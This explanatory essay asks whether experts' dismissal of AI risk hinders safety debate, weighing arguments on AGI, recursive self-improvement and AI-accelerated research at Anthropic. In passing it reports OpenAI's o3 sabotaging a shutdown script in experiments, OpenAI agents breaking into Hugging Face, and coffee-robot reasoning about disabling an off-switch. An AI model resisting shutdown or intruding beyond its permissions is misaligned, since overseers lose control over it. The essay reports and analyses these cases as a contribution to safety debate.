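# Does Public Dismissal of AI Risk by Technical Experts Hinder Discussion of Safety? The Evidence on Disagreement about AGI

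## What is disputed, and what counts as dismissal

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Practitioners, the people who build or study machine-learning systems, disagree among themselves and with AI safety researchers (some people are both) about what AGI would be, whether AI could rapidly improve itself, and how much priority research into its dangers deserves. These questions bear on existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and severe loss of human control over the future. Some well-known practitioners publicly dismiss that risk, and others say that such dismissals discourage discussion and delay precautions. Testing this causal claim first requires distinguishing dismissal from ordinary doubt and defining what a hindered discussion would look like.

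### The three questions

Definitions of AGI vary enough to produce disagreement on their own. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, apply the term to AI that can match or surpass human-level intelligence on a range of different tasks, though they say they have no very precise definition in mind. The news site Cybernews set a more demanding standard when it polled 103 AI researchers in October 2026. As Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports, an AGI had to perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Even with that definition, 22.3% answered that AGI already exists and 3.9% that nobody can build it. The sample is too small to represent the field, but it shows that researchers can disagree even when given the same definition. Yann LeCun, formerly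 chief AI scientist at Meta, rejects the term, yet he expects machines eventually to surpass people in every domain where people are intelligent, which most people would call AGI.

A timeline, or forecast of when AGI or another stated level of capability will arrive, is therefore hard to interpret until the forecaster gives a definition. Superintelligence is a higher bar than AGI and means AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field.

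Designing AI is intellectual work, so a sufficiently capable AI could do some of it. In recursive self-improvement, an AI improves the next AI, which then improves its successor. If this process speeds up sharply, it becomes an intelligence explosion. In the Cybernews poll, 26.2% of respondents said that AI can already improve itself in this way with little human involvement, while 35% expected this to take between three and 25 years. People can accept that AI could improve itself recursively and still doubt that an intelligence explosion would follow. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed that July by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, says that those companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that it is "hard to predict exactly how much this will accelerate AI progress".

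How much priority safety research deserves depends partly on facts and partly on how people think scarce money and attention should be spent. Much of the research concerns alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend. The fear of misaligned systems relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as staying switched on and gaining resources. Someone who accepts that claim may report a high p(doom), the informal name for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, and may want most of the effort to go into preventing one. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes an AI ethics camp, whose notable voices include the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, that wants attention on harms AI already causes, such as biased hiring systems. Some in this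 camp regard talk of extinction as a distraction. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), LeCun names centralized control of AI as the biggest danger, because AI "will mediate all of our information diet".

### From 1965 to 2026

Both sides of the argument were in print by the end of 1965. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician Irving John Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". organism.earth's collection of quotations from Good includes his forecast that such a machine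 would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century.

In December 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the field's optimism in a paper for the RAND Corporation, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965). Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover an important mathematical theorem. Dreyfus pointed out that the chess program Simon had written with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old novice in October 1960, and that five government agencies had spent about 16 million dollars on machine translation without getting a usable translator. Throughout the field he saw dramatic early success followed by unexpected difficulty. His explanation was that people notice cues at the edge of attention, tell essential features from accidental ones and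 tolerate ambiguity, and that programs for digital computers could do none of these. Ordinary digital computers have since beaten the best human chess players and learned to translate, so his claim about their limits now looks wrong, though his account of what programs could do in 1965 still holds.

Seymour Papert, an AI researcher at MIT, replied in a draft titled *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. In the preface he mocks Dreyfus for reviving an "old game" of "curious arguments", and he then goes through the charges against Simon one at a time, under a chapter heading about whether anyone had lied. Dreyfus had compared the field to alchemy and accused its leaders of producing "intellectual smog". People have mixed argument with insult since about the start of this dispute, but in this first round the insults did not stop either man from answering.

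Disappointment with AI did more than Dreyfus's criticism to reduce talk of human-level machines. In the 1970s, and again from the mid-1980s into the early 1990s, the field went through "AI winters", when interest and funding fell after grand forecasts had failed. Britain's Science Research Council sharply cut its support for AI after the critical Lighthill report of 1973. Most researchers retreated to narrow AI, systems that each do one kind of task, and work on general intelligence continued as a small subfield. The winters also gave many computer scientists a practical reason to dislike talk of superintelligence, whatever they thought of the arguments, because renewed hype could lead to further funding cuts.

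The subject returned to wide attention around 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that a superintelligent machine could threaten humanity. Brundage (2015), reviewing the book for the journal *Futures*, judged it markedly clearer and more rigorous than the earlier literature, and Fisher and Severini credit the book with a huge influence on elite opinion. On 30 May 2023, the signatories of a one-sentence statement declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war (Center for AI Safety, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). Less than two weeks later, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, cited the warning when he proposed steps toward global governance of AI. Fisher and Severini object that he presented it as the uniform judgment of experts, when the experts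 were deeply divided.

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into the software platform Hugging Face and the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and others called for slower development. Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang called the extinction warning nonsense, according to Euronews' *Doomers vs boosters* (2026). By November the US government was still relying on a voluntary arrangement to screen new models before release, and Pinker was still arguing about the difference between AI safety and AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

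### Who is on which side

AI practitioners disagree among themselves about the risk, so the dispute is not simply between them and safety researchers. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun for work on neural networks, signed the 2023 statement. So did Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard textbook on AI, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Meta's leaders did not. The Standard's *Doomers and boosters* (2026) notes that LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist at the time of the statement, has spent years dismissing his two fellow laureates' warnings as overblown. It also observes that most of the people raising the alarm now work inside AI companies, in academia, or in both.

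AI company employees are now prominent in this debate. The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, puts the chance that AI leads to human extinction at 10% or more and calls that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. A signature is weaker evidence of belief than an estimate like Nanda's, because the employees asked the US government to support tools for slowing automated AI development if the need arises, and a person can want that option without expecting catastrophe. They also chose to sign, so their number is not evidence of what colleagues who did not sign believe.

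Heidy Khlaaf once worked on safety at OpenAI but now, at the AI Now Institute, doubts the evidence behind extinction claims. Several of the most vocal participants are not practitioners. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for two decades that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity, is a self-taught theorist, Steven Pinker is a psychologist, and Marc Andreessen is an investor. People also change their positions. OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman signed the extinction statement in 2023, was describing AI's advance as gradual and manageable by mid-2025, and said in September 2026 that it might be time to slow down, according to Business Standard's *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*.

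### Disagreement, skepticism and dismissal

People disagree when they give different answers to the same question, even without hostility. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarizes a poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet. The newspaper asked them how likely advanced AI is to cause human extinction or a comparable permanent loss of human control before 2050. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology put the risk between 60 and 80%. Others said the risk is low and the evidence for it very weak, and still others said nobody knows enough to give a number.

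Skepticism is doubt about a risk claim, supported by reasons others can examine. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă* (November 2026), drawing on a WIRED article, reports an example from Khlaaf. She said that people often discuss human extinction without quantifiable evidence, while concrete technical dangers, such as AI in the operation of nuclear systems, call for rigorous evaluation. Her remark is skepticism even if she is mistaken, because a safety researcher can respond with evidence or argue that an unprecedented event will never provide the kind of numbers she wants.

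Dismissal means publicly saying that a claim deserves no serious attention instead of answering the argument for it. TechSpot reports that when the Wall Street Journal asked LeCun whether AI would become smart enough to threaten humanity, he replied, "that's complete B.S." Taken alone, his reply contains no argument that a listener could check.

In Time's interview *Yann LeCun*, LeCun described some of the people who imagine disasters as being "in the business of being paranoid", which is dismissal. But when the interviewer asked why he was so sure that AI would not threaten the world, he began by restating Yudkowsky's argument in order to answer it. "Dismissal" therefore describes statements better than it describes people. A newspaper editor who wants a short quotation will keep the insult and cut the reasons, so a count of dismissive headlines would overstate how often practitioners refuse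 to argue. Still, readers who see only the headline see only the dismissal.

Many dismissals go after motive. Andreessen, whom Fisher and Severini quote, sorted the pessimists into "naive ideologues" and "self-interested opportunists". LeCun, speaking about forecasts of mass unemployment, told an audience not to listen to AI chief executives because they have "a vested interest in propping up the power of the products they sell", according to Fortune (2026). He may be right about the interest, and it matters when a chief executive asks the public to trust a claim that outsiders cannot verify. It has no bearing on an argument whose steps are all public. (Doubt can have ulterior motives too, and the term politicized skepticism covers doubt voiced to achieve something other than better understanding.)

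People on the worried side do the same thing to their critics. PC Gamer's *Will AI grow so powerful it can threaten us?* put LeCun's "B.S." remark in a headline and added that this was the attitude to expect "from any company with so much skin in the AI game". The writer is a journalist who calls AI "a worrisome subject", so the example is little evidence about safety researchers, but the sentence dismisses LeCun because of his employer's interests and doesn't answer his view. Alexander (2026), *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, is harder to classify. Scott Alexander, a blogger who takes the risk seriously, calls Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable" and then undertakes to respond to it. Readers may well find this attack on Pinker's conduct offputting, but Alexander does not dismiss Pinker's arguments, because he goes on to answer them.

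### What "hinders discussion" could mean

The charge against dismissive experts runs together at least four outcomes, and evidence about one of them often says nothing about the others.

One disputed question is whether public dismissal keeps researchers from speaking about AI risk. In the preamble to the 2023 statement, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organizers wrote that "it can be difficult to voice concerns about some of AI's most severe risks" and that they hoped to open up discussion. They did not say why it was difficult. Ridicule from colleagues is one possible reason, but so are contracts, commercial secrecy and fear of looking foolish in ten years. One possible mechanism is pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group misjudge what most members believe. If most researchers were privately worried and each thought the others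 were not, a few confident dismissals could keep them all quiet. The signatures of 2023 and 2026 show that years of dismissal did not silence everyone, but not how many people would have spoken sooner without it.

Another question is whether researchers enter safety work. A researcher can talk freely about AI risk and still choose another career because a supervisor considers the topic unserious or because safety jobs are scarce.

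The charge also concerns what the public and lawmakers believe and do. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that dismissive experts have persuaded the country that there is nothing to discuss. However, a legislature can still ignore a worried public.

The last outcome is whether the arguments improve. They improve when people find the cruxes, the questions whose answers would change their view of the larger dispute, and then look for the answers. One way to do this is an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree design and carry out a study together. Another is a forecasting tournament, in which domain experts may have to defend their forecasts against superforecasters, generalists chosen for their record of accurate short-range predictions. Dismissal could hinder this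 work by removing the best critics from the exchange. It could also provoke people to state their case better, so this outcome and the first can move in opposite directions.

| Outcome | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| Researchers speak about the risk | Interviews and anonymous surveys that compare private belief with public statements; testimony from company staff |
| Researchers enter safety work | Career histories, hiring and funding records, interviews with people who considered the field and left it |
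| The public and lawmakers change their beliefs or actions | Opinion polls, experiments that expose people to dismissals or warnings, legislative records |
| The arguments improve | Forecasting tournaments, adversarial collaborations, and exchanges in which a participant concedes a point or names a crux |

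## The arguments about AGI, self-improvement and priority

An expert who dismisses a bad argument does little harm, so criticism of dismissive experts depends partly on how good the dismissed arguments are. Some of these arguments are strong, and others have gaps that critics found long ago. Events in 2025 and 2026 have also made several arguments on both sides more or less convincing.

### Tool or agent

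Many practitioners think of AI as a tool, which produces an answer when somebody asks for one and otherwise does nothing. Most of the fear is about agents, systems that choose one action after another in pursuit of a goal. (Surveys find clusters of researchers around each picture.)

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that even a very powerful AI could remain a tool. His example was Google Maps, which works out a route, displays it and leaves the driving to a person. But a person who can't follow a complicated plan will approve it on trust, and people who want things done will tire of approving every step. Turning a language model into an agent also takes little work, because a short program can prompt the model for the next action, carry it out, feed back the result and repeat.

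People have since built many such agents. Newport's *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* calls them a relatively common technology that millions of software developers use with minimal issues. The tool view was therefore wrong as a forecast of what people would build, but it still holds as a claim about responsibility, since a person supplies the agent's goal and permissions. A safety researcher can accept that claim and remain just as worried, because instrumental convergence requires only that a system pursue a goal, regardless of where the goal came from.

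### Whether language models can reach human level

LeCun has long argued that language models are a dead end, partly on mathematical grounds. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has an independent chance *e* of sending the answer permanently off course, the chance that an answer of *n* tokens stays correct is (1 − *e*)^*n*. If *e* is one in a thousand, that chance is about 37% for 1,000 tokens and less than one in 20,000 for 10,000 tokens.

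The algebra is right, but the assumption is doubtful, because a model can notice a mistake and go back. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, contrasts the models of 2023, which could not reliably add four-digit numbers, with one that solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, says more cautiously that OpenAI reported an AI-generated proof about the Navier–Stokes equations. Either way, a system whose errors compounded as LeCun described could not sustain useful work for 88 hours.

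LeCun also argued that text leaves out most of what people know about the physical world. On a podcast in early 2022 he said that no language model, however large, would learn from text that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were answering such questions correctly within about a year. The bad example doesn't refute his broader point that describing the physical world well is different from acting well in it.

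The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus makes the related argument that systems which learn statistical patterns fail on problems unlike their training data. In March 2022 he published an essay titled "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". The AI researcher François Chollet designed his ARC tests to measure that weakness, using puzzles that people can solve without preparation. On the interactive version, ARC-AGI-3, the best frontier model scored about half a percent in March 2026. In September the ARC Prize Foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing context.

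So the claims that progress had hit a wall and that these systems would stay helpless on unfamiliar puzzles were both wrong. The claim that language models *alone* cannot reach human level is harder to judge. The gap between Astra's two scores shows how much the surrounding software can matter, and Marcus has long said that language models would need other components. If a language model reaches human level with the help of search, memory and a proof checker, he and his opponents could both say they were right.

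Naam expects superhuman machines in mathematics and parts of programming, but he points out that the strongest models still need far more training data than people, struggle to learn reliably from ongoing experience and fail at some tasks that people find easy. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) lists the gap between clean tasks and messy real work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. Researchers have tried to measure this gap with simulated vending machines and a real café whose AI manager has to handle staff, suppliers and government paperwork.

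### Good's argument and Chollet's answer

A machine that could design better machines would not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his premises show only that the machine could design a better successor. Each successor might not arrive sooner than the last if good ideas become harder to find or if research has to wait for something else, such as chips. Most specialists seem to accept that an explosion is at least possible. In a 2025 survey cited in Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026), 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to one.

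In November 2017 Chollet, then at Google, published "The implausibility of intelligence explosion", the best-known attack on Good's conclusion. He argued that general intelligence does not exist, because every mind is specialized for the problems of its own environment. He also argued that most human intelligence lies in civilization's books, tools and institutions, so a cleverer brain alone would achieve much less than Good supposed. Finally, he argued that science already improves itself, since its discoveries help scientists make more, yet it progresses at a roughly steady pace while using ever more people and money.

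Yudkowsky replied within weeks, in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had supported his first argument with the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that all problem-solving methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky answered that the real world is much more orderly than a random draw from all possible worlds. People function on the Moon, where none of their ancestors evolved, because it has enough in common with the Earth. He is right. A dangerous machine would only have to be better than people at real-world problems, and the theorem doesn't rule that out.

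According to the same reply, human brains outperform those of other primates across an extremely broad range of environments. This also weakens the argument from civilization, since a chimpanzee raised among books and tools does not become an engineer. Civilization greatly increases what a brain can do, but the quality of the brain still matters a great deal.

Chollet's argument from science is the strongest of his three. The usual reply is that scientists' brains stayed the same throughout, so the history of science shows what happens when knowledge improves and the researcher does not. That is fair, but it doesn't address Chollet's other point, that problems get harder as the easy ones run out. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence of this in industries as different as agriculture and semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research effort. Yudkowsky seems to accept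 that the outcome depends on this. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* identifies the key issue as the return on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much further improvement a mind gets by applying its gains to improving itself. Both sides' conclusions therefore depend on the same quantity, which somebody could in principle measure.

### A worked example

Suppose AI capability, on some agreed scale, first doubles in 12 months, and each later doubling takes *k* times as long as the one before. Then *n* doublings take 12 + 12*k* + 12*k*² + … + 12*k*ⁿ⁻¹ months.

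| Doublings | Capability | *k* = 0.7 | *k* = 1 | *k* = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 3 | 8× | 26 months | 36 months | 48 months |
| 5 | 32× | 33 months | 60 months | 109 months |
| 10 | 1,024× | 39 months | 120 months | 511 months |

When *k* is below 1, the total time never exceeds 12/(1 − *k*) months. For *k* = 0.7 the limit is 40 months, so the formula gives unlimited doublings before month 40. When *k* is exactly 1, capability grows exponentially at a steady rate. A CITP blog post from Princeton University compares this case to a savings account that pays 1% interest, which grows exponentially without making anyone rich quickly. At *k* = 1.3 capability keeps growing, but the tenth doubling alone takes more than ten years.

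For about the first two years the three cases look fairly similar. At month 24 capability has grown roughly 6-fold, 4-fold and 3.5-fold, and measurement noise could hide differences of that size. By month 36 the explosive case has passed 64-fold, while the steady one has reached only 8-fold. Proof that *k* is below 1 may therefore come very late, and two quick doublings in a row are weak evidence about the tenth.

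Cunningham and colleagues use a continuous version of this example. They define *E* as the percentage by which the rate of discovery rises when the technology itself improves by 1%, with outside inputs such as human labor and computing power held fixed. Progress speeds up if *E* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1. The two versions are linked by *k* = 2^(1−*E*), so *k* = 0.7 corresponds to an *E* of about 1.5 and *k* = 1.3 to about 0.6.

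Real systems can't double without limit, and the formula fails well before month 40. One reason is that developers need time to train and test each model before it can help build the next. If no doubling could take less than three months, the explosive case would settle into steady growth of 16-fold a year, which is extraordinarily fast but would not make capability infinite in month 40. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues more generally that infinite growth in finite time is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest, and that growth can be faster than exponential without leading to it. Refuting the prediction of infinite growth therefore doesn't show that the process would be slow enough to manage.

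### The evidence of 2026 on the strength of the loop

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes AI taking over the company's AI research in stages. Staff wrote everything themselves until 2023, then used chatbots for short pieces of code, and now use agents that write entire files. This does not by itself show that the next improvement will come faster, a question Cunningham and colleagues made a rough attempt to answer.

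They multiply three quantities. The first is how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows, which they put at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each been roughly tripling every year. The second is how much capability rises when algorithms improve, which they put at about 6.5 on a scale based on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score across many benchmarks. The third, and least certain, is how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable. For the product to exceed 1, each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by more than about 15% (1 ÷ 6.5).

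To estimate the actual figure, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Over a similar period, Anthropic's engineers went from no clear benefit to a self-reported fourfold gain in productivity. That is about 9% a point, below the 15% threshold. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would make the true number lower still. But 9% is an average, and they expect the gain per point to be rising, so the most recent points could be worth more than 15%. In a note for METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, two of them call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

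Naam is more skeptical and estimates that the loop would need to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. His best evidence is OpenAI's data on its own research. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. The task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time stayed near 15 minutes through the first seven months of 2026. In METR's coding tests, the equivalent figure for one leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, had been three hours. Naam concedes that the tasks differ, but the gap still suggests that benchmarks exaggerate how much of a researcher's job a model can do unaided, and anyone who forecasts from benchmarks should explain it.

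Later evidence counts against Naam on another point. In September he saw no sign that progress was speeding up. In November METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025. METR had spent 11 weeks from mid-August examining the company's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that these could not explain why it had lasted. The result depends partly on unreleased models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*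 that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump.

The figure is uncertain. The index favors tasks that are easy to check, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate the comparison. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgment. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team. In informal polls, Anthropic staff told METR that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. People were also still in charge of the research, and CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*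 reports METR's caution that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training.

Anthropic's conclusion changed during these months. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarizes the threshold in the company's safety policy as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. In August Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached this threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already reached the threshold. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes the filing, which bases the decision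 on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress. Zinner also notes that Anthropic wrote in a document dated the day before that its newest released model had probably not met the threshold.

Neither METR's finding nor Anthropic's decision establishes that an explosion has begun. A doubled pace is compatible with every column of the table above, because it is one change in speed and doesn't show what the next will be. Anthropic was also adding computing power throughout, whereas a self-sustaining loop has to speed up without any growth in outside inputs. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of the feedback with the growing difficulty of further progress. In its model, rapid progress can occur without self-amplification, and self-amplification can begin before anyone sees an acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take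 part in the study, calculates that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds, which the doubling alone does not show.

There are several arguments that self-improvement will fizzle. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares the AI agent to a robot that picks only low-hanging apples. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, as summarized by Noahpinion, find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last. Data may also run short. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that AI can generate its own training problems in mathematics and programming, where checking an answer is easier than finding one, but may not be able to do so for other kinds of work. Cunningham and colleagues likewise think that, in the near term, AI progress is more likely to accelerate only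 in easily checked skills than across the board. Patel replies that AI research is one of the easily checked fields and that automated researchers would each do about 50 times as much work a week as a person. METR looked for bottlenecks that would take effect within 12 months and saw no evidence of significant ones, though it has little confidence in that conclusion.

By late 2026, the claim that AI does not speed up AI research has become hard to defend, at least in Anthropic's case. A skeptic can still reasonably doubt that the self-improvement loop sustains itself.

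### "It is too far away"

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. But when to start on precautions depends on how long they take as well as how far off the danger is. If AGI were 30 years away and making it safe took 25, people would have to start within five. A stronger version of Ng's argument is that researchers can't do useful safety work on machines whose design they don't know. This had some force in 2015, when hardly anyone expected language models to dominate the field.

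This argument has less force now, because the systems that worry people are similar to ones researchers can already study. Forecast timelines have also shortened. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, from November 2026, Mowshowitz reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months. Mowshowitz himself puts the chance that superintelligence fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. These are opinions, and forecasters from Simon and Good onward have expected thinking machines too soon. Newport still holds that superintelligence is "many, many key technical innovations away". But concluding that nobody should prepare requires being very sure of that, and the failed predictions on both sides give little reason for such confidence.

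Noah Smith, the economist who writes Noahpinion, offers a different reason not to make an intelligence explosion the center of attention. If one is possible, he argues, slowing AI progress by half would only move it from, say, 2028 to 2030, and alignment research could not keep up once it started. Even without an explosion, he expects AI to become superhuman in most domains. His argument depends on the extra years being worth little, but someone who thinks two more years of safety research could prevent a catastrophe would value them very highly.

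### "We can switch it off"

In September 2019 LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador published "Don't Fear the Terminator" in *Scientific American*. They argued that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. In their view, natural selection gave that drive to humans and other social animals, and a machine would not have it unless somebody built it in. LeCun shared the article on Facebook, where several of the field's best-known researchers joined the argument.

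Russell answered with a toy problem. A robot's only reward, worth 1, comes from fetching coffee. There is a small chance *p* that a person nearby will switch it off first, and the robot can press a button that disables the person. Leaving the person alone is worth 1 − *p* on average and pressing the button is worth 1, so the best policy is to press it whenever *p* is above zero. The robot has no survival instinct or wish to dominate anybody, and presses the button only because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off.

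When Bengio asked for his response to this, LeCun replied that the robot's reason to protect itself disappears once the coffee has arrived, and that a designer would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended goal without safeguards. He said that if bad behavior appeared anyway, people could add new terms to the objective or build a second machine solely to neutralize the first, and he expected the specialized machine to win.

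LeCun is right that a safeguard fixes the toy problem. If the robot loses *c* points for disabling a person, pressing the button is worth 1 − *c*, and the robot leaves the person alone whenever *c* exceeds *p*. But this protects only against harms the designer thought of. A robot that loses points for disabling people may still lock the kitchen door, for example. Russell set out to show that self-preservation can arise without a survival instinct. LeCun's reply did not refute this, so the central argument of the *Scientific American* article fails as a general claim. But Russell's example cannot show that real designers would be so careless. By the end, they disagreed mainly about whether designers would foresee the important failures or be able to correct them in time.

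Russell's remedy is to make the machine unsure of what people want. He and colleagues including Hadfield-Menell and Dragan modelled this idea in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Suppose a robot thinks a planned action has an even chance of being worth +10 or −8 to its owner. Acting at once is worth 1 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the robot instead waits for an owner who knows the true value and stops only the bad action, the result is +10 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 5. The robot therefore does better by letting its owner decide whether to switch it off. The result weakens if the robot becomes certain of the value or if the owner often judges badly. Nobody has shown how to reliably give a large language model this kind of uncertainty.

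Experiments have since produced something like the coffee problem in real models. Palisade Research, in *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models* (2025), gave models mathematics problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when the instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then found that the resistance disappeared when the instructions made clear that the shutdown took priority over the task. This suggests that the models were trying to finish their work and placed no value on survival, which fits both Russell's explanation of the problem and LeCun's view of how to fix it.

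The intrusion into Hugging Face is harder to reconcile with LeCun's position. Newport, who thinks superintelligence is a fairy tale, calls OpenAI's experiments reckless and says the company removed restrictions on its agents because it badly wanted progress on a hacking test. If he is right, capable people left out safeguards under ordinary competitive pressure. The case undermines the assumption that people will always have prepared for the moment when they need to turn an AI off. It doesn't refute the claim that they can turn it off, because the agents did not resist an attempt to do so.

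### "It distracts from present harms"

The distraction argument assumes that attention is scarce, so that each hour spent on extinction is an hour not spent on biased hiring systems or lost jobs. That is plausible for a newspaper's front page or a legislature's calendar, but less so for research, where the two subjects often draw on different people and money. Some research also serves both, such as work on methods for finding out why a model made a decision. Experimenters have tested whether hearing about extinction makes people care less about present harms.

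Newport argues that belief in superintelligence causes harm now, because people who think humanity's fate depends on winning a race worry less about the damage they do along the way. Fisher and Severini likewise find that belief in a coming transformation creates pressure to be first to achieve it. The belief could cause this harm even if it is correct. Newport ends by calling for intervention against the leading companies, which is close to what many people worried about extinction want. A person can therefore reject the extinction argument and still support some of the same restraints.

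### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published the most complete skeptical position in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they think people can and should remain in control of it, and that its effects will unfold over decades. They still consider it important, and compare it to technologies such as electricity and the internet.

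Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of a method from the products built on it, and both from the adoption of those products. Each stage can move only so fast. Factories took decades to benefit from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and working methods around it. The need for safety slows adoption further in fields such as medicine. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. A capable system gains power only when people give it access, so they expect much human work to shift toward supervising and limiting AI. They conclude that governments should build resilience, the ability to absorb many kinds of failure, and avoid drastic measures that would concentrate control, such as restricting AI to a few licensed companies.

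The evidence on adoption partly supports them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. Smith counters that businesses tend to ignore a technology until it becomes worth buying and then adopt it quickly, so a long delay may precede a sudden change.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is weakest when applied to AI companies themselves. Slow adoption in hospitals and factories does little to limit a company that can use a model in its own research as soon as the model exists. METR's findings are about that setting. Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that a research breakthrough still has to pass through the rest of the economy before it changes the world. That answer works well for productivity and jobs, but less well for a system that escapes control,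 which might not wait for customers to adopt it. Their skepticism still helps the discussion, because they say which observations would count against their view. In November 2025 they published a joint statement with the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress.

### Facts, definitions and values

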